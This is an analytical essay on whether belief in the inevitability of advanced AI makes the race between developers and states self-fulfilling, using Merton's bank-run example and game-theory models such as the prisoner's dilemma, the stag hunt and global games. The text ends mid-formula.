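# Inevitability beliefs as self-fulfilling prophecies in AI competition

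## What the claim says and how it could be true

The inevitability belief is the belief that someone will build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whatever any one company or country does. "Advanced" here means AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Several of the people trying to build it also say that it could end in catastrophe, and they explain going ahead largely by appealing to the inevitability belief. Critics reply that the belief is what sociologists call a self-fulfilling prophecy, one that helps bring about what it predicts. People who expect a race prepare for one, and their preparations give everybody else a reason to expect it too.

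Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models), set out the developers' argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that if one company declines to build powerful AI, others will do it nearly as fast. He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the economic and military value is enormous and no enforcement mechanism exists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026), he has since called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while urging developers to slow down enough to steer safely.

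Anthropic has used the same reasoning to change its own rules. It originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, arguing mainly that the risk depends on what all developers do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So, if the stated reason is the real one, Anthropic loosened its commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, before they had done it.

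The developers can either race (go as fast as possible) or pace (hold capability progress to what safety work can match). They claim that one developer pacing alone does not improve safety.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defined his subject as a "false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which makes the false idea come true. In his invented example, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound and holds a large part of its resources in liquid form, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. One Wednesday, some two dozen factory workers turn up to take out their money. Other depositors see the queue and join it, since whoever waits may get nothing. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so after two days the rumour is true, and the depositors can cite the collapse as proof that they were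 right from the start.

Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't change when astronomers predict its return. In another of his examples, which is closer to AI competition, two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

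If the bank had been bankrupt all along, the rumour, the queue and the failure would have looked the same from the street. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Michael Biggs (2011) separates the two cases by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed. Depositors' trust would save a sound bank but not a bankrupt one, so in the second case the belief that the bank would fail was simply accurate. The equivalent test for AI is whether developers and governments would race less if they had the same chips, money and rivals but no longer believed the race was unavoidable. Nobody can run that experiment, so the dispute has to rest on indirect evidence.

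Biggs's account of real bank runs gives reason for caution about the analogy. Runs did force some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals. But studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which he places Merton's parable, found that the banks that failed already differed in fundamental ways from those that survived, and there is little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail. So even in the textbook example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, most of the damage would probably have happened anyway, and belief added some disruption. The same could easily be true of the AI race.

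Biggs also requires that the people involved misunderstand how their expectations produce the outcome. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so he does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI fits this requirement awkwardly, because an executive who says that he races only because the others do has understood the mechanism, and is more like the driver than the depositor. Expectations can cause the race either way, but the remedy differs. Better information would help a misinformed depositor, whereas a driver who wants to change sides needs everyone else to change at the same time.

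Merton had little faith that correcting people's beliefs would stop self-fulfilling prophecies. He gave more credit to institutions such as deposit insurance. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the four years around the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits. Other banking laws took effect at the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of insurance. But an insured depositor has no reason to join a run on the bank, whatever he expects other depositors to do.

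### Three beliefs that travel together

"It's inevitable" can mean that the technology will exist sooner or later, that rivals are racing now, or that one's own restraint would change nothing. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Even if advanced AI were certain to exist by 2150, it wouldn't follow that anyone is racing today, or that a developer who slowed down would have no effect on when it arrives or how safe it is. Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) compares the jump from "eventually" to "now" with reasoning that, since one will die someday, it might as well be today. He proposes attaching a number of years to every claim of inevitability. He thinks the near-term claim then fails, because pushing the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars and, by his count, only two companies are doing it. Asking for a date is a good idea, though his count looks too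 low, since Mint's column *Data-centre slowdown* puts Chinese models only a few months behind the leading American ones.

Rivals can race to build a machine that never works. They can also race only because they see a competitor racing, in which case that competitor's restraint would change a great deal. Restraint can be futile even when there is no race. For example, a small laboratory far behind the leaders could close without anyone else changing their plans.

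In practice people slide from one claim to the next. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Elon Musk explaining in June 2025 why he went into AI despite his fears. He said "it's happening whether I do it or not", so he would rather take part than watch. The remark is about what other people are doing. It supports his decision to join only if his joining adds nothing to the race, but rivals tend to notice another well-funded competitor.

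"Changes nothing" is also ambiguous. A pause that fails to prevent advanced AI might still delay it by some months, or change who develops it and how carefully. The claim in Anthropic's policy is narrower than Musk's, since it concerns one developer pausing while the others continue.

The claim that the technology will exist eventually is mostly about what is physically and technically possible, so belief can affect when it arrives much more than whether it does. The other two claims are about what people will do, and believing them can make them true. If every developer has concluded that restraint is futile, none will pause in response to another's pause, so pausing alone really will be futile.

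### The four links

For the belief to cause the race, four things have to happen, and each of them might not:

- People who direct AI development hold the belief. The link breaks if they only profess it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that researchers now say China will build AI if they don't, but that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began, which is some ground for suspecting an excuse found later.
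- The belief changes what they do. Borretti describes how it might: an executive who takes superintelligence as given concludes that his company must build it first, and a security official concludes that his country must win. The link breaks if both would have done the same for money or power.
- Rivals see the change. Secrecy would break this link, and so would inattention.
- What rivals see strengthens their own belief that the race is on. It fails to do so if their minds were already made up, or if they read the evidence another way, say as a bluff.

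In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Grace Werner (2024) describes a self-reinforcing loop between the United States and China. American companies present AI as a winner-take-all contest to gain support in Washington. If Chinese leaders believe this message, they have every reason to try to catch up. Their effort then justifies more haste in the United States, and the cycle repeats.

Werner's evidence is weaker than her logic. China did restrict exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion chip investment fund. But Werner herself presents these as responses to American export controls, which a government may respond to regardless of what anyone believes about AI. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so part of the effort came before the rhetoric. She also notes that if China lost hope of catching up, it might try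 to halt everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips, which would be a dangerous response to the same signals but not a race.

The strength of the loop matters as much as its existence. If each extra dollar one side spends draws fifty cents from the other, a first dollar brings fifty cents, which brings twenty-five, and so on, until the two sides' added spending totals about two dollars. The belief has then doubled the initial increase, and spending levels off. If each dollar drew more than a dollar in response, spending would climb until something else stopped it. The claim that the belief feeds the race is compatible with both cases, which call for very different levels of alarm.

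### Payoffs, determinism and the games in between

One rival explanation says that the prize is enough. Amodei speaks of trillions of dollars a year and a "glittering prize" that makes any restraint hard to impose. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market now rides on the AI story. Mint's columnist adds that companies which have sunk huge sums into training models must show revenue soon. The same pull works on individuals. An OpenAI researcher who fears the worst can reason that quitting would hardly alter the odds, while staying pays a six- or seven-figure salary. (*Making Sense of the Death Race* sets out this reasoning but thinks it overdone, and puts much of the behaviour down to over-optimism and to a professional culture that has grown used to enormous risks.)

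The other rival is technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible," a remark Garrison Lovely cites in his newsletter Obsolete. In its sensible form, the view is that once the ingredients are widely available, many teams can take the next step, so one team's refusal matters little. Amodei makes a similar point when he says that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple and that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. If determinism is right, the inevitability belief is accurate but does not affect the outcome, like the astronomer's forecast.

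Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when belief can matter. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to an actor, including all its drawbacks and risks. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. In a simple example, two developers each decide whether to race or pace.

Two rival developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the other does. A developer that races wins the prize if its rival paces itself and avoids defeat if its rival races. So both race, although both would be better off if both paced themselves. Expectations don't affect this choice. A developer would race even if it were sure that its rival would pace itself, so both would still race if nobody held the inevitability belief.

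Or they may be in a coordination game, which has more than one equilibrium, so each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The stag hunt fits this case. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone goes hungry. Pacing is like hunting the stag, in that each developer would rather pace if the other will and race if the other won't. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable, and the developers' expectations of each other decide which one they get. Merton's depositors were in the same position, and this is the kind of game in which an inevitability belief can do real damage.

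Journalists and developers tend to call both situations a "prisoner's dilemma." They differ in whether a developer would still race if it were certain that everyone else would pace. Anthropic has in effect said that it would not, in some circumstances. It promises to match its competitors' reduction of risk, delaying its own models if necessary, once it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If the company means it, its situation is a stag hunt. If it would find a reason to go ahead anyway once those conditions were met, racing was its dominant strategy all along, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei thinks authoritarian governments would race regardless, and a single actor like that can undermine cooperation among the rest.

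The three explanations can each be partly true. The prize may explain why anyone wants advanced AI, and widespread know-how may explain why several teams can attempt it, while belief in inevitability determines how fast they go and whether anyone seriously tries for an agreement. Other beliefs also drive the race. One is that the first company to build a self-improving model will pull permanently ahead, which Mint's columnist doubts because the lead keeps changing hands. That is a belief about payoffs, so a developer could race because of it without thinking the outcome inevitable.

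Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the claim. Developers' statements show who professes the belief, and the decisions they used it to defend give some indication of whether it influenced them. Game models can be used to work out when a change in expectations would change a choice, and laboratory experiments test whether people behave that way. Past arms races show how rivals interpreted each other's moves. The behaviour of markets and states is the best evidence for the payoff explanation, and the record of independent invention is the best evidence for determinism. Climate research bears on whether fatalism reduces effort. The letters, pledges and pauses of 2023 to 2026 are attempts to reverse the self-fulfilling loop by giving rivals visible examples of restraint.

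## Game models: when expectations decide and when payoffs do

The chance that racing ends in catastrophe can determine whether two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, but a small example with invented ones shows how the same two developers move from one game to the other as that chance grows.

### Two developers and one risk

Two equally capable developers each choose whether to race or pace. They choose only once, without seeing each other's choice. If both pace, AI arrives later but safely, and each developer gets a payoff of 10. If only one races, it takes most of the market and gets 16, while its rival gets 8. If both race, neither pulls ahead and each gets 12.

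Racing also risks a catastrophe that lowers each developer's payoff by 40, whoever caused it. The chance of this is r if one developer races and 1.25r if both do, because each pushes the other to cut corners. On average, a lone racer therefore gets 16 − 40r, a lone pacer gets 8 − 40r, and two racers get 12 − 50r each.

With r = 0.1, one developer's payoffs look like this (its rival's are the mirror image):

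| r = 0.1 | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | 4 |
| Race | 12 | 7 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both race and get 7, although they could have had 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Doubling the risk changes the game:

| r = 0.2 | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 2 |

Now a developer does best by copying its rival, as in the stag hunt. If the risk is higher still, pacing wins in both columns:

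| r = 0.5 | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | −12 |
| Race | −4 | −13 |

Comparing the formulas gives the turning points. Against a pacing rival, racing is better if 16 − 40r > 10, or r < 0.15. Against a racing rival, it is better if 12 − 50r > 8 − 40r, or r < 0.40. Both developers prefer a race to mutual pacing if 12 − 50r > 10, or r < 0.04.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races | Game |
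|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Racing is dominant, and both prefer the race to mutual pacing |
| 0.04 to 0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | Coordination game |
| Above 0.40 | Pacing is dominant |

In the coordination range, a developer has to guess. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival's pacing. Pacing is then worth 10p + (8 − 40r)(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth (16 − 40r)p + (12 − 50r)(1 − p). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the least confidence at which pacing is worthwhile:

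p = (4 − 10r) / (30r − 2)

At r = 0.16 this is 6/7, so even modest doubts about the rival are enough to start a race. At r = 0.2 it is 1/2. At r = 0.3 it is only 1/7, so a developer will pace unless it is nearly sure that its rival won't.

An inevitability belief means a p close to zero. Suppose r is 0.2 and both developers put p at 0.3. Both race, and each can then cite the other's racing as proof that it was right. If both had put p at 0.7, with the same technology, money and fears, both would have paced. This meets Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because changing the belief changes the outcome. The belief makes no difference at r = 0.1, where racing is dominant, or at r = 0.5, where pacing is dominant. In this example, an inevitability belief can create a race only when r is between 0.15 and 0.40.

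Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general form of this calculation. A developer should cooperate if, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate, cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting. They list five factors, of which one is trust and the other four are payoffs: how much both gain from cooperating, how much a developer loses by cooperating alone, how much it gains by exploiting a cooperative rival, and how bad things get if nobody cooperates. They add that trust and payoffs affect each other. If a developer can see that its rival has little to gain from exploiting it, it has more reason to trust the rival, which makes cooperation worth more to both.

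### When the developers disagree about the danger

The example so far assumes that both developers see the same risk, which is plainly not true of the AI industry. If one thinks r is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.2, the less worried developer races whatever the other does. The more worried one, if it knows this, can get 0 by pacing or 2 by racing, so it races too, although it would have paced with an equally worried rival. Its rival would have raced anyway, so its expectation of a race wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy. Such an expectation is self-fulfilling when a worried developer mistakes an equally worried rival for a less worried one, races, and so gives that rival a reason to race.

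Askell and her colleagues describe the same problem in words. A company that underrates the risks sees less downside to exploiting a careful rival. The careful rival then expects to be exploited, and expects more harm from it because the company that underrates the risks would be in the lead. If the race works this way, convincing the less worried developer of the danger would do more good than reassuring the more worried one, who already understands the situation correctly.

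Two developers can agree on the probability of catastrophe and still be in different games, because the probability and the size of the loss enter the formulas only as a product. If the loss were 400 instead of 40, the coordination range would run from 1.5% to 4%. So a company that counts only its own lost profits can be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that also counts everyone else's lives can find pacing dominant. The percentages in the table therefore don't show where the real thresholds lie.

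The example can't explain a developer that thinks catastrophe very likely and races because everyone else does. With r above 0.40, it should pace even if no other developer does. To justify racing, it has to believe something the example leaves out, most obviously that its own presence at the front makes the outcome safer.

### Is catastrophe worse than losing?

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016), is more pessimistic than the worked example. As restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each of several competitors has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, everybody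 gets zero.

Suppose two competitors have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If the one behind would run any risk rather than lose, it drops all its precautions and scores 0.7. The leader can then keep a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win, which leaves roughly an 80% chance of disaster. If their capabilities were closer, the leader would need an even lower safety level to win.

Much of this depends on giving disaster a payoff of zero. If the payoff from losing is zero or more, disaster is never worse than the most complete defeat, and a competitor facing such a defeat has nothing to lose by gambling. Modelling cannot settle whether these payoffs are the right way to value human extinction, or even a permanent loss of control over one's own country.

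In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each either race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure they base on expert surveys. The model puts no upper limit on how bad losing control is relative to the value of a safe win. Depending on how bad it is and how far one state leads the other, the result is one of four "worlds". In one, both states race, and in another, both pause. In the "trust" world, each state wants to do whatever the other does. In the "subversion" world, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because recklessness is its only chance of winning.

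Under their formulas, if the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, racing is dominant when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a coordination game, and above that pausing is dominant. These values assume that the more capable side nearly always wins. When the winner is harder to predict, skipping safety gives less of an advantage, and doubling that uncertainty lowers the coordination range to about 0.8 to 2.2. So even a winner-takes-all prize doesn't make racing dominant if a state thinks losing control of a superintelligence is at least somewhat worse than winning is good.

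Roussel and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of moratorium the paper defends. The more important reservation is that pausing is perfectly safe in the model, as it is in the worked example. If a careful developer could also lose control, the case for mutual pacing would be weaker.

### The argument from decisive advantage

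People who think the race is unavoidable usually reply that the prize is unlike any other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that rejects this argument, quotes one advocate as saying, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If the first country to build the technology can dominate everyone else, each country has so much to gain from winning and so much to lose from coming second that racing is the right choice whatever its rival does.

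In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) break the case for racing into four assumptions before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of intellectual work. The racers assume that AGI will soon be feasible, that controlling it while competitors lack it allows world domination, that national security depends on who develops it first, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

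Suppose that in the worked example a lone racer gets 24 instead of 16 and a lone pacer gets 0 instead of 8, with everything else unchanged. Against a pacing rival, racing now yields more than pacing for any r below 0.35, up from 0.15. The prisoner's dilemma therefore covers more than half of the former coordination range, so the argument is right that a decisive prize can make racing dominant where it wasn't before.

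The larger prize also makes expectations matter at high risks. Defeat now does a developer so much harm that racing is always the better reply to a rival who races, so pacing is never dominant. Below r = 0.35, a developer races whatever it expects its rival to do. Above 0.35, its choice depends on whether it expects its rival to pace. At r = 0.5, for example, it paces only if it is at least 54% confident that its rival will too, whereas with the smaller prize it would pace regardless.

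Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept in *The Manhattan Trap* that the winner could gain a decisive advantage, but they object to holding the risk fixed while the prize grows. An AI that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. They also think that only an extremely fast jump in capability would give one state such an advantage, and that such a jump would be the hardest to control. A rival that saw it coming might attack the data centres before the project finished. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a handful of people power over their own country as well as over its enemies, which conflicts with the aim of defending democracy.

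If they are right, a developer can't move from a prize of 16 to a prize of 24 and keep the risk r at 0.1. If the risk rises to 0.4 along with the prize, racing is no longer dominant, but pacing then requires 80% confidence that the rival will pace too. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. (Their printed table works only if the second player's payoff is read first.) With those numbers, a state needs to be just over 11% confident that the other side will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. They conclude that verification of an agreement could work even if it were far from perfect. The general point is sound, but the threshold is low because they chose 10 for mutual cooperation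 and only 2 for a lone defector.

Another of their examples isolates the role of expectations better. The United States is close to being able to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as just as disastrous as losing control. So it goes ahead. If it put that chance at 5%, it would hold back, even though its technology and its fear of losing control would be the same. However, the example leaves out China's reaction, and an American project might itself raise the chance of a Chinese one from 5% to 20% or more.

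Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. They argue that such an advantage may require being many steps ahead, and that a lead of one step may achieve little. Big leads are also hard to keep. No AI company can yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing a finished model, and competitors can train on the leader's outputs or sabotage its data centres. A runaway acceleration in AI research might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage.

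Their argument falls slightly short of turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In their initial game, mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, and racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, so they say that racing is no longer dominant. But a developer with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race, because racing is just as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. If racing alone were worth 2, a developer would need to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. They do say that only the order of the numbers matters, and that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would lower the value of racing alone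 further. But they set that further reduction aside, and their game becomes a stag hunt only if it is included.

The two camps disagree mainly about one cell of the table, the value of racing while the rival paces. Those who see a prisoner's dilemma think an unopposed winner would do better than under mutual restraint, even allowing for the danger, while those who see a stag hunt think the winner would still run too large a risk of destroying itself. They disagree far more about how dangerous the technology is than about human nature or whether trust is possible. Two RAND reports from 2026 leave room for both outcomes. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risk to his games could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General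 Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both readings in a single model in which states' beliefs about costs and timing matter.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleakest result in this literature from a different assumption. Waiting is valuable when a mistake would be irreversible, but the fear of coming second reduces that value. In the paper's "fatalistic equilibrium," the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

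With a small change to the worked example, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects a developer's best response to a racing rival. Suppose that a second racer adds no risk, so that the chance of catastrophe is r whether one developer races or both do. Against a racing rival, a developer then gets 12 − 40r by racing and 8 − 40r by pacing. The expected loss from catastrophe, 40r, is the same either way, so racing is better by 4 however terrible the catastrophe. This is the game-theoretic core of the argument "if we don't build it, they will". A developer that considers itself the most careful would go further and say that its own racing lowers the risk.

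But the cancellation happens only if the rival races. Against a rival who paces, the developer gets a safe 10 from pacing or 16 − 40r from racing, so pacing is still better whenever r is above 0.15. In this one-shot version, the futility of pacing alone keeps a developer from leaving a race single-handedly, but it doesn't rule out mutual pacing. People who conclude that restraint is impossible because theirs would achieve nothing while a rival races overlook the case where the rival paces too.

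### When rivals can watch and respond

AI companies release models every few months and study each other's closely, so a game with a single blind choice describes them poorly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two profit-seeking firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the better of the two firms' models stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, there is a risk at every moment of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the model gets further ahead of safety research.

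The model has three ranges of risk. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at high risk only pacing is, and in between both are. The boundaries depend on the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them (β), and the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed (g). Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk, averaged in a suitable way over a race, is below (1 − g)(α − β). A permanent race stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α. The width of the middle range is therefore (1 − g)β. If one firm's progress didn't reduce the other's profits, β would be zero and the middle range, where expectations decide the outcome, would disappear.

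In one numerical example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the risk is 0.9. A leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 if it races as well. Slowing down alone costs it only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares solely about profit still won't do it. If its rival would slow down on catching up, the same firm would pace.

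The prisoner's dilemma is missing from these ranges because firms can retaliate. The lower boundary lies exactly where mutual pacing becomes more profitable than mutual racing, which in the worked example happens at r = 0.04, not at 0.15. A firm that breaks away from mutual pacing gets a head start only until its rival notices, and after that both race for good. If the head start is short enough, breaking away isn't worth it. Askell and her colleagues had made a similar point about repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which can come to resemble stag hunts. Mutual pacing is therefore possible over a wider range of risks than the one-shot game suggests, and so is a race that exists only because each firm expects it.

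These results depend on each firm being able to see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret for a time before release. At intermediate risks, pacing can then be sustained only if the delay is short, while mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research advances nearly as fast as the firms can develop their models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits, which works against pacing. They also assume that both firms know exactly how large the risk is, and therefore agree about it, which favours pacing.

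*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, relaxes a different assumption. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be of a kind that never stops. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium is a race that is certain to end in disaster, even if both firms would have preferred to stop. If it is weaker, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and if it is weak enough, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The suspicion that a rival will never stop, whatever one does, is about as close as a formal model comes to the inevitability belief.

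### People racing, and incentives that make a race

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes between whether people are racing and whether their incentives favor racing. Two developers at r = 0.5 in the worked example might still race out of habit or excitement, or because each misjudges the danger. An observer would see frantic spending and secrecy, yet either developer would gain by stopping, even if the other carried on. Conversely, two developers at r = 0.1 might be pacing because neither has thought of racing yet, although each has every incentive to start.

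The fact that developers are racing is therefore weak evidence that any of them has to. Inferring incentives from behaviour can do harm. A developer that sees rivals hurrying and concludes that racing must be their dominant strategy will also conclude that no reassurance could slow them down, so it won't offer any. Askell and her colleagues see a similar risk in their own method, which treats companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this is true, and they caution that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling".

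Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a version of this reasoning to governments. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI between states was yet under way, pointing out that governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download. A state that began racing could therefore start a race that would not otherwise have happened, as in the loop that Werner describes. They are more confident that racing changes how the opponent perceives its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that would race no matter what, because they don't think such an opponent exists.

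Developers' stated preferences don't show which game they are playing either. *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm wants to slow down if its rivals do, as in a stag hunt. But a developer at r = 0.1 would also sincerely prefer a pause that bound everybody, because it would get 10 from the pause and 7 from a race.

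## Models of uncertainty: higher-order beliefs, common knowledge and public signals

In the coordination range of the worked example, where r (the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe) is between 0.15 and 0.40, a developer's choice depends on p, its confidence that its rival will pace. The example did not explain what determines p. Game theorists have found conditions under which the payoffs determine it, although mood or rhetoric might do so in other cases.

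### Risk dominance

Mutual pacing is the better equilibrium for both developers, but a developer that is unsure of its rival also has to consider what happens if it guesses wrong. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten formalized this concern as risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, a choice is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to make either choice, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

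In the worked example, this means setting p at 1/2 and comparing the average payoffs:

| r | Pacing | Racing | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5.8 | 6.8 | Race |
| 0.20 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.5 | Pace |

At r = 0.16, each developer gets 10 if both pace and 4 if both race. Racing is still risk dominant, because a developer that paces alone gets only 1.6.

This doesn't yet explain why anybody would put p at 1/2. A developer that has watched its rival for years presumably has a better guess.

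### Private estimates and a single cutoff

In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and each player observes them with a small error of its own. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players have to make the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero.

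Suppose that neither developer knows r. Each estimates it from its own tests, with an error of up to 0.01 in either direction, and has no other information about the risk.

A developer whose estimate is below 0.15 races, since racing is then better even against a rival that is certain to pace. A developer whose estimate is 0.155 faces a 28% chance that its rival's estimate is below 0.15, in which case the rival will race. It can therefore be at most 72% confident that the rival will pace. Pacing at this estimate requires 92% confidence, so it races too. Its rival can work this out, so a developer at 0.16 faces at least the same 28% chance of a racing rival, needs 86% confidence to pace, and also races. Racing spreads to higher estimates in this way, by smaller and smaller steps.

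Pacing spreads from high estimates to lower ones. A developer whose estimate is above 0.40 paces whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer whose estimate is just below 0.40 needs hardly any confidence that its rival will pace, and it knows there is nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is above 0.40, so it paces too.

The two chains of reasoning meet at about 0.20. A developer right at the cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below it, so it thinks the rival is equally likely to pace or race. At r = 0.20, a confidence of one half is exactly what pacing requires. (With errors of up to 0.01 the cutoff is 0.198, and it approaches 0.20 as the errors shrink.)

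The developers can reach the same outcome without going through all these steps. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that when many identical players face such a choice, each can treat the share of the others who will cooperate as equally likely to be anything from none to all, and choose the best response to that.

This result counts against the claim that the inevitability belief causes the race. Suppose the true r is 0.17. Both developers race and get 3.5 each, although they could have had 10. Each races partly because it expects the other to, so expectations are still part of the cause. But the payoffs and the errors in the estimates already determine those expectations, so a speech about inevitability doesn't change them. Morris and Shin distinguish whether players can get stuck in an outcome they all dislike from whether more than one outcome was possible. In this case the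 developers are stuck in such an outcome, and it was the only one possible.

The remedy would then be to change the payoffs, and a small change can be enough. If mutual pacing were worth 11 instead of 10, the cutoff would fall from 0.20 to 0.18. Any developers with estimates between those values would switch from racing to pacing, including many who would already have paced if they had trusted each other.

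Real developers satisfy the assumptions only loosely. The result requires that both developers estimate the same risk, that both understand the kind of errors in those estimates, and that neither can rule out that its rival has seen an estimate at which racing or pacing is dominant. Two companies that have argued in public for years about the size of r, and know that they disagree, do not fit this description well. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the result to any number of players and choices, but find that the surviving outcome can then depend on fine details of the errors. With a dozen developers and governments, nobody could calculate the cutoff with confidence, even if only one existed.

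### What a public signal changes

Now suppose a government publishes its own estimate of r. Both developers see it, and both know that the other has seen it. A developer whose private estimate is well above the published one will guess that its rival's estimate is lower than its own, because the published number is evidence about what the rival probably found. It no longer thinks the rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so the argument for a single cutoff can fail.

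Morris and Shin work out when this happens in an investment game, where investing pays only if conditions are good enough or enough others invest. Let σ be the typical error of each private estimate and τ that of the public one. There is always a single equilibrium if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

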